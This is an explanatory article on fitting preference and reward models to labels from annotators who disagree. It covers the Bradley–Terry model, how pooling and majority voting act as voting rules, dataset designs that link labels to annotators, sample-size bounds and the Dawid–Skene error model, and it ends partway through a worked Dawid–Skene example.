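# Learning models of human preferences from annotators who disagree

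## What a preference model is and what averaging hides

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts people's judgments, such as which of two answers someone will prefer or whether someone will find a comment toxic. Developers fit these models to labels from annotators, people who judge items one at a time, usually for pay. They then use the model's predictions where asking annotators would take too long, mainly in training chatbots, which requires judging far more candidate answers than any group of people could read.

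Annotators often disagree. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Pairs of contractors still agreed only about 73% of the time, which the paper calls quite high for such a complex task. Most developers average out these disagreements before or during training, which loses information about who wants what.

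### Ratings, comparisons and the labels made from them

A rating places a single item on a scale, such as the 1-to-7 scale that InstructGPT annotators used to score overall quality. A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator prefers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could score them. Annotators can also supply many comparisons at once by ranking responses. Putting nine responses in order gives 36 comparisons, one for each pair.

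When several annotators judge the same item, someone has to decide what the model will train on. Majority vote makes the most common answer the label and discards the others. A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in learning from disagreement, and one item from it shows how much this choice matters. Four annotators rated, from −5 to 5, how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are to being paraphrases. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4, so no answer has a majority. The mean is 1.25, a mildly positive rating that none of the four gave. The soft label puts a quarter of the weight on each rating, which preserves the split between the two annotators who rated the pair negatively and the two who rated it positively.

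Even a soft label doesn't record which annotators gave which answer. Suppose half the annotators call one comment toxic and half call a second comment toxic. The two soft labels are identical whether the same half objected both times or the two halves had nobody in common. Only labels linked to individual annotators can distinguish these cases, which is why Leonardelli and colleagues set one task to predict an item's soft label and another to predict a particular annotator's answer.

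### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model turns comparisons into scores. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y), and most developers connect these numbers to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

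Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

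Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the observed choices probable. If an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, that comparison contributes a log-loss of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training lowers the sum of these terms over the whole dataset. A lead of 1 for the response that the annotator preferred costs 0.31, while a deficit of 1 costs 1.31, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The same loss works with soft labels. If a share q of annotators preferred y, and Δ is the score gap in favour of y, the loss for that pair is

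−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ))

The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q, which is zero exactly when the predicted probability σ(Δ) equals the share q. Entering each annotator's vote separately gives the same minimum.

In practice the reward model is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. During training, the chatbot writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot limits how much training can exploit errors in the reward model.

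### What a pooled model estimates

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the person who made the comparison. Developers fit a pooled model to everyone's labels as if one person had given them, and its probabilities can be read in two ways. One reading is that they describe a single judge who sometimes makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues built some of this into their method by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people keep making errors even when one option is far better. The other reading is that the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn from the population. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) presents this second reading as the canonical one.

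Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the second reading as an equation. For a person h whom one draws at random,

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = average over h of P(y preferred to y′ | x, h)

The pooled model thus estimates an average of the annotators' individual probabilities. This average describes the eventual users only if the annotators resemble them.

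Suppose 60% of a population prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer A with probability 0.2. The pooled probability of preferring A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. This is a mild preference for A, which nobody in the population has. The first group has a gap of about 2.20 in favour of A, and the second has a gap of about 1.39 in favour of B. The pooled gap also differs from the average of the two groups' gaps weighted by group size, which is about 0.76, because the model averages probabilities and the logistic function is not linear.

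Suppose a chatbot must show one of the two responses, and a person is pleased if it is the one they would have picked. Barreto and colleagues describe the choice as a game with two versions. In one version, the player chooses a response before learning who will receive it. The best choice is A, which pleases 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 62% of people overall. In the other version, the player learns who the person is before choosing, and gives A to the first group and B to the second. This pleases 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of people. Showing A and B at random in proportion to their popularity does worse than always showing A, pleasing only 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%.

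If z stands for a person's probability of preferring A, the first version pays max(average of z, 1 − average of z) and the second pays the average of max(z, 1 − z). The second figure can never be smaller. How much larger it is depends on how widely z varies between people, and the pooled probability contains no trace of that variation. These three populations all have a pooled probability of 0.62:

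| Population | Best single choice pleases | Choosing for each person pleases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A with probability 0.62 | 62% | 62% |
| 60% prefer A with probability 0.9, 40% with probability 0.2 | 62% | 86% |
| 62% always prefer A, 38% always prefer B | 62% | 100% |

A developer with a perfect pooled model could not tell which row of the table applied. Training separate models for separate people would be wasted effort in the first row but could please everyone in the third. The figures in the last column are upper limits because they assume the developer knows each person's probability exactly. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), real preference datasets pool anonymous annotators with very different tastes, values and expertise, so it is often impossible to find out which row applies.

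Taking a majority vote before fitting makes matters worse because it makes a divided population look closer to unanimous, and the effect grows with the number of annotators. In the middle row's population, 38% prefer B to A. If three random members vote, A wins about 68% of the time, and a model trained on the winners learns a gap of 0.74, compared with the pooled gap of 0.49. With 101 voters, A wins about 99% of the time and the gap is close to 5.

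With three or more responses, pooling also becomes a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the pooled scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats its rivals. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for every response. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by their actual win rates.

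Suppose 55% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X, and that annotators compare all three pairs equally often. X beats each rival 55% of the time. Y beats Z every time and X 45% of the time, an average of 72.5%. The pooled model therefore ranks Y first, although a majority prefers X to either alternative. If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority winner, X wins both its contests and ranks first. Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent projects reduce their data this way, and that this amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts the majority contests a response wins. Either winner is defensible, because nobody ranks Y last and X has more first choices. But the reduction looks like data cleaning, so a developer may not notice that it can change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

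Neither rule takes account of how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. This helps the majority a little but hurts the poorer applicants a great deal. In an example with invented numbers, information about the grant makes a response one unit less useful to each of the richer 80% of users and ten units more useful to each of the poorer 20%. Including it raises average usefulness by 1.2 units per person, yet if everyone picks the response that is more useful to them, 80% of the comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the applicant's income "hidden context" because it affects the labels but is never given to the reward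 model as an input.

### From error to information

Early work with paid crowds treated disagreement as a defect. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) compared labels from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with experts' "gold standard" labels to see whether the workers could replace expert annotators. The two sets of labels agreed closely on all five language tasks. If each item has one right answer, extra voters help to find it, and the same logic appears in preference data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three annotators' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which is a gain if the goal is to match the researchers' view. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected the premise of a single right answer. Their workers read sentences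 and marked the medical relations in them. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split over a sentence in which antibiotics were scarce and DDT was used to control the insects that spread typhus, since only a careful reader would infer that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo and Welty took the split as a measure of how vague the sentence was. They argued that stricter guidelines would have removed the split by forcing people into choices they did not believe in. They still classed as low quality any worker who kept departing from the crowd and agreed with no one else.

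Much of the information that Aroyo and Welty recovered was about the sentences. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave more weight to differences between people. She argued that some questions, such as "Is this comment toxic?", may have no single true answer. She proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right, and she urged researchers to publish every annotator's labels, with as much background information as they can responsibly release. She treated errors, such as lapses of attention, separately, and listed distinguishing them from real differences as an open problem. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that annotation practice still treats disagreement mainly as noise. Their review is a thematic reading by critics of that practice,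 so it is better evidence that the practice persists than of how common it is.

Developers who accept that some disagreement is worth keeping face two questions. The first is how to model people who differ when each annotator labels only a small part of the data and some of the labels are mistakes. The second is whether synthetic proxies, such as a rule that the shorter response wins or a language model playing the part of a person, can replace human annotators.

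## Collecting labels that can be traced to each annotator

A developer can fit a pooled model using only a list of items and their labels. To model how annotators differ, the developer also has to know which labels came from the same person, and different people have to label enough of the same items for their labels to be compared. The developer has to plan for both before labelling starts.

### What a dataset has to record

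Each label needs at least an annotator identifier, a code that shows which labels came from the same person. The code need not reveal who that person is. Barreto and colleagues, whose reward model adapts to each user, ask only for this kind of code, and they consider it a small demand because whoever collects the labels already has the information.

The other data to collect depends on the model. Predicting how a population will split over an item requires labels from several annotators, because a single label can't show a split. Predicting a particular person's answers requires that person to label several items. Having people label the same item more than once shows how often they contradict themselves, which is the most direct measure of random error. Recording traits such as age or political views makes it possible to predict the answers of someone who hasn't labelled anything, if those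 traits are related to the answers.

A dataset should also record how each item was presented to the annotator. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had some people read pairs of chatbot responses and others listen to them. Participants got the two responses one after the other, in varying order, and tended to rate the second one higher. The researchers could adjust for this because they had recorded the order. For the raw choices of "first", "second" or "tie", Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01 for audio and 0.03 for text (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). These choices referred to position, so two people who preferred the same response but got the pair in opposite orders counted as disagreeing.

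### The item-by-annotator grid

It helps to picture a dataset as a grid with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. A label fills the cell where the two meet, and a repeat label adds a second entry to a cell. Here are four ways to fill a small grid:

```
         Full grid     Scattered     Own items   One label each
         a b c d e f   a b c d e f   a b c       a b c d e f
item 1   x x x x x x   x . . x . .   x . .       x . . . . .
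item 2   x x x x x x   . x . . x .   x . .       . x . . . .
item 3   x x x x x x   x . x . . .   . x .       . . x . . .
item 4   x x x x x x   . . . x . x   . x .       . . . x . .
item 5   x x x x x x   . x x . . .   . . x       . . . . x .
item 6   x x x x x x   . . . . x x   . . x       . . . . . x
```

In a grid of labels, each row shows how opinions of one item vary, and each column shows one person's opinions. Soft labels can't show whether the same people objected to two comments. Finding that out requires annotators who labelled both. In a full grid every annotator did, in a scattered grid some did, and in a grid where each annotator labelled only one item, none did.

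*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes two collections of safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. For DICES-350, the researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, and the dataset has ratings from 104 of them for all 350 conversations, on 16 safety criteria. For DICES-990, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of the 990 conversations on 24 criteria. Each conversation has ratings from 60 to 70 people, or 35 to 40% of the raters.

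DICES is well suited to studying disagreement because it has so many labels per item. If half the population would call a conversation unsafe, the share who do so in a random sample of 104 people has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 29 points in a sample of three. Each annotator also rated many conversations, so a researcher can test per-annotator models by hiding some of a person's ratings and trying to predict them. But 350 conversations cover little of what people discuss with chatbots. The annotators also judged safety instead of choosing between responses, so their labels cannot directly replace the pairwise comparisons that train a reward model.

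PRISM, from which Broukhim and colleagues took their conversations, uses the "own items" design. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, and rated the responses on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the numbers. They rated only their own conversations, about five each, so each conversation has ratings from only one person. Liu and colleagues show how the ratings become pairwise comparisons. In their example, a participant asked who the president of South Africa was, and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. Most people would presumably make the same choice, since Zuma had left office, but nobody else rated that conversation. A model trained on PRISM has to infer which preferences are personal by comparing people across different conversations.

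The advantage of this design is that the annotators wanted the answers they were judging. To see whether that matters, Broukhim and colleagues compared the original ratings with those of outsiders who read the same responses. The averages differed by only 0.4 points out of 100, so neither group rated the responses much higher overall, but the two groups could still have disagreed about many individual responses.

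A scattered grid can be extremely sparse. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses from a set of 1,761. Their ratings fill 0.3% of the grid, and two participants picked at random have about a 1.4% chance of having rated any of the same responses. This makes comparing individuals nearly impossible, but the dataset records age, gender, ethnicity, country and political views, so it can support comparisons between groups.

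| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Annotators per item | Items per annotator | Type of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 recruited | 104 | 350 | Safety ratings |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 | 60–70 | About 340–400 on average | Safety ratings |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 1 | About 5 | Response ratings, 1–100 |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,761 responses | 1,095 | 3.1 on average | 5 | Five ratings, each on a 5-point scale |
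| Broukhim and colleagues | 100 pairs of responses | 94 | About 9 for text, 9 for audio | 20 | Ratings, 1–100, and a choice with ties |

The choice of responses also limits which differences between annotators any grid can show. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries, done by the team behind another dataset, Community Alignment. It found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If both responses in a pair appeal to the same taste, adding annotators won't show how people differ. Ali and colleagues tried to widen the range of responses by instructing a chatbot to answer, for example, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality.

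Traits are informative only if enough annotators share them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses more than 100,000 conversation-annotator pairs, apparently from the DICES collections. Ten of the annotators identified as Indigenous, and the researchers knew of no earlier work that studied this group as a predictor of ratings. With only ten people, one or two who have unusual views can make the whole group seem different, and having the same people rate more conversations wouldn't fix this.

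### More annotators or more labels from each

Barreto and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose a developer draws m annotators at random from a population and each labels n items. For a given model, let the training loss be its average error on these labels, and the population loss its average error on new labels from the whole population. The loss is the log-loss of the previous section, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

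|population loss − training loss| ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss across one person's labels, averaged over people. B is the variance between people's average losses, and it is large if the model predicts some people's labels much better than others'.

The proof treats each annotator's average loss as one observation. Its variance is W/n + B, so the average over m annotators has variance (W/n + B)/m. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, then gives the bound. Collecting more labels from the same annotators shrinks W/n towards zero but does not change B/m. If the sample contains too many people with an unusual taste, more labels from the same people measure that taste more precisely but do not make the sample more typical.

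The bound is conservative. If people do not differ, B is zero and the real error vanishes as n grows, but the formula still leaves 2g/3m. When people do differ, some error remains however large n is, and only more annotators can reduce it.

Suppose the developer can afford k labels in total, so that k = mn. The variance becomes

(W + nB) / k

Dividing the labels differently has no effect on the first term, while the second grows with the number of labels per person. The bound is therefore smallest at n = 1, with a different random draw from the population for every label. The table shows the bound for invented values of W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, with δ = 0.05:

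| Annotators | Labels from each | Total labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.084 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.084 |

About 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT. With these values, unlimited labels from 40 people give a much weaker guarantee than ten labels from each of a thousand. The formula ignores the cost of recruiting and instructing each new person, and Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that collecting only a few labels from each of many people may not be feasible. In their experiments, predictions for new annotators improved as the number of training annotators rose, which fits the theory, but all these annotators were simulated, with fixed likes and dislikes for 13 features of a text.

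Collecting one label per annotator minimises the bound but leaves no way to learn an individual's preferences. The bound limits how misleading the training loss can be for a model already chosen. It doesn't guarantee that the data contain enough information to find a good one. The previous section's three populations range from one where everyone prefers response A with probability 0.62 to one where everyone's preference is fixed, with a mixed population in between. With one label from each person, 62% of the labels favour A in all three, however many people take part.

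A second label from each person distinguishes these three populations. If everyone judges the pair twice, and each person's two judgments are independent given their preference, the answers match 53% of the time where everyone has the same probability of choosing a given item, 76% in the mixed population and 100% where preferences are fixed. This shows how much people differ, but predicting a particular person's preferences on new items requires that person's labels on a range of items.

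A second result covers models chosen by training. It replaces g with a larger quantity that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could select. Letting a model treat each person differently increases that number. Doing so has no benefit if everyone agrees, but it can be worthwhile if people disagree. Barreto and colleagues limit the increase by sharing most of the model across people and fitting only a few numbers to each person. In their simulations, 30 comparisons from a new person were enough to adapt the model. A sensible collection plan would therefore recruit widely but still ask each person for more than one label. How many would depend on how much of the model is shared.

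### How many annotators give a reliable average

Sometimes a developer wants only an item's average rating. Broukhim and colleagues measured how many annotators that takes, using 100 pairs of responses from PRISM and about nine people per pair in each format. Their measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses as opposed to the annotators or random error. For one person's rating it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio. If R₁ is the value for one annotator, the value for an average of k annotators is

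R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

By the usual convention, reliability from 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and from 0.75 to 0.9 is good. Three annotators are enough for moderate reliability in audio, and four in text. With about nine, the researchers obtained 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, and the formula implies that text needs ten to reach good reliability. The estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for text is 0.65 to 0.79, and the difference between text and audio was not statistically significant.

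The same pattern appears outside preference data. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) collected five ratings for each of 1,000 political texts and ten for each of another 300. Only about half the annotators chose the most common score for a text, but the average scores were reliable.

A reliable average means that another panel from the same pool would probably produce similar averages, not that the annotators agree. The intraclass correlation treats a person's stable dislike of long-winded answers as error, just like an accidental click. A reliable average also may not carry over to other conditions. When Broukhim and colleagues picked the response with the higher average in each pair, the readers and the listeners chose the same winner in only 53 cases out of 100, about what chance would give. They agreed more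 often when the averages were further apart, so pairs with similar averages explain part of the mismatch.

Some items need fewer annotators than others. Broukhim and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o rate every response, and found that people agreed more on pairs whose GPT-4o scores were far apart. One person's ratings picked the same winner as the full panel on 76 to 78% of the pairs with the widest score gaps, compared with 49 to 52% of those with the narrowest. They suggest using three annotators per pair but only two where the gap is wide, which cuts the cost of those pairs by a third. This makes sense for finding the panel's winner, but it is riskier for studying minorities, because it removes annotators from the pairs where GPT-4o's scores predict agreement and could miss people who disagree there.

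*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes a way to choose how many annotators should label each item in a new task. Researchers first collect more labels than they expect to need. For each possible number of annotators from three upwards, they draw that many at random for each item, calculate agreement and repeat the process 100 times. They then look for the smallest number at which the spread of the 100 agreement scores is not significantly above a chosen threshold. At that number the measured agreement is stable, though it may be low. Low agreement can mean that the task is subjective, the guidelines are unsuitable or the annotators are unqualified, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone.

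### How recruitment, rating scales and disagreement change the trained model

A larger sample reduces chance differences but not bias in who takes part. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced sample but ended up with too few conservatives, older adults and people from gender minorities. They also removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers.

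The remaining participants rated responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotyping. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, which would turn a 50% chance into 45%. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Agreement within each group was low on toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group tested, so a label for "women" or "conservatives" is an average over people who disagree.

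To test whether these differences affect the trained model, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 0.05 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

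These scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a check of 50 responses but applied one standard to every model. The results are good evidence that the choice of annotators changes how a chatbot behaves. They don't show that the models trained on White participants' ratings would seem more emotionally aware to Black users, who might apply a different standard.

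The rating scale mattered too. Training on 5-point toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with the original models. Collapsing the same ratings to three points reduced the improvement to 0.225, and collapsing them to two, with neutral answers removed, reduced it to 0.198. These comparisons measure the effect of discarding detail after collection. If participants had used a 2-point scale from the start, some of those who chose "neutral" would have had to choose one of the two ratings.

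Turning ratings into choices raises a similar problem. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, readers who chose a winner had rated it 42 points higher on average, while listeners had rated theirs only 28 points higher. A rule that treated gaps below 30 points as ties would therefore erase more of the listeners' preferences than the readers'.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement, using the same 5-point toxicity ratings:

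| Treatment of an item's ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average and round | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, breaking ties at random | 0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries information that majority voting destroys. The ranking supports a narrower conclusion, because averaging also removes the disagreement yet did about as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did hardly better than picking one person's rating. When about three people rate on a five-point scale, all three will often give different answers. The random tie-break then picks one of those answers, whereas an average uses all three.

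The training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 examples, while keeping one label per response gave 1,761. Participants' ratings differed in about 85% of cases, so the unanimous set had only about 260 examples. That rate is weak evidence of deep disagreement, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings, and three people answering at random would differ 96% of the time.

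Even so, the comparison gives a practical reason to store every rating with its annotator's identifier. A developer can produce any of the five versions from those records, but can't recover the other four from the majority votes alone.

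## Telling mistakes from real differences of preference

A dataset that records who gave each label shows where annotators disagreed but not why. The cause determines what a developer should do about the disagreement.

A slip is a label that the annotator would take back on reflection, such as one made by clicking the wrong button. An unclear task leaves annotators to guess what they should judge. When asked whether a comment is offensive, one person may report their own reaction while another estimates how most people would react. An ambiguous item has more than one reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. Finally, people may differ in taste or values. One annotator may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, while another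 never does.

Slips tend to cancel out when more people label each item. Clearer instructions help when the task is unclear, and added context can settle some ambiguous items. But collecting more labels won't make two people with different tastes agree.

Chew and colleagues turn these distinctions into a statistical framework. The label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

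- μ_j, the meaning of the item that people share
- δ_ij, the annotator's own stable reading of that item
- β_j, the difficulty or ambiguity of the item
- ρ_i, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness or carelessness
- σ_ijt, momentary noise from tiredness or distraction

No separate term captures the effect of an unclear task. Annotators who understand the instructions differently will disagree consistently, so their disagreement is counted in δ or ρ and looks like a difference of taste. Some mistakes are also consistent. Chew and colleagues imagine an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. This person gives the same label each time, even though it is wrong by their own standards.

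### Why people disagree about chatbot responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

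The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
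| Refusal because the chatbot can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%. The samples are small, so a share near 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points even with 100 pairs. The causes also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which helps explain why refusals are a much more common cause of disagreement there.

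Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. Their table makes this plausible but doesn't test it. The "errors" in its last row are mistakes in the chatbot's response, such as invented facts, and no row covers annotators' mistakes. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. If one response is much longer and the annotators split, different preferences about length are a natural explanation, but they could also have split because they chose at random. The errors row could also contain annotators' mistakes, because someone who prefers a response with an invented fact may have missed it. When three of the researchers independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (on the same scale as Krippendorff's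 alpha).

Ordinary reward models could not identify the pairs that divided annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores signalled strong disagreement, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even after training on every annotator's label. In theory, such training pulls the predicted probability towards the actual split among annotators, but the models evidently could not predict that split for new pairs. A model that gave each response a mean score and a variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response an annotator preferred just as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did.

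People who choose different responses don't always have different preferences. They may find both responses acceptable and pick one only because they have to. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed that requirement. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which can reasonably be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three judges, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most judges had accepted.

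This is a useful warning about forced choices, but the 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared opinion than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had ticked boxes at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. On the stricter test of unanimous support, 21.5% of prompts had two or more such responses, compared with about 18% under random ticking. With 107 prompts, that difference could easily be chance. Chua and colleagues also collected written reasons. The examples they print are coherent, which is better evidence that participants meant what they marked, though the examples are only illustrations.

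### The Dawid–Skene model

The classic method for handling annotators' errors dates from 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often observers are wrong without knowing the right answers. The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody sees. Each annotator has an error table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. Here is a table for someone who recognises "yes" items well but says "yes" too often:

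| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truth is "no" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The model also assumes that annotators make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. The probability that the true label is k is then proportional to

(share of items whose true label is k) × (product over annotators of the probability of their answer if the truth is k)

Using this formula requires the error tables, and filling in the tables requires the true labels. Expectation–maximisation gets around the problem by alternating between the two:

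1. Start with the votes. If two of three annotators answered "yes", give "yes" a probability of 2/3 for that item.
2. Fill in the error tables as if these probabilities were fractions of items. An annotator who answered "no" to that item gets 2/3 of an error on a "yes" item and 1/3 of a correct answer on a "no" item. Add these up over all items, divide each row by its total, and update the overall share of "yes" items.
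3. Use the new tables in the formula to recalculate the probabilities for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is the expectation step and step 2 is the maximisation step.

Weighting votes by annotator accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever answer is true, and they vote yes, no and no. With even prior odds, "yes" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and "no" gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "yes" is 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.80. At least six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to vote no to outweigh the one with 0.9.

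The model can learn these accuracies from agreement alone. If "yes" and "no" items are equally common, the 0.9 annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other only 52% of the time. For two annotators with accuracies a and b,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The left side is 0.16 for each pair that includes the best annotator and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Multiplying the two values of 0.16 and dividing by 0.04 gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 for the best annotator, so a is either 0.9 or 0.1. Ruling out 0.1 requires assuming that annotators are right more often than not.

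This calculation measures agreement and calls it accuracy. The two are closely related when an item has a true answer and people err independently, but not when people disagree about values. Suppose five annotators judge 100 comments and agree on 60. On the other 40, three consistently take one side and two take the other, and nobody makes a slip. To keep the arithmetic short, let each annotator have a single accuracy and keep the prior odds even:

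| Round | Accuracy of the three | Accuracy of the two | Probability that the three are right on a divided comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.63 | Over 0.999 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Almost 1 |

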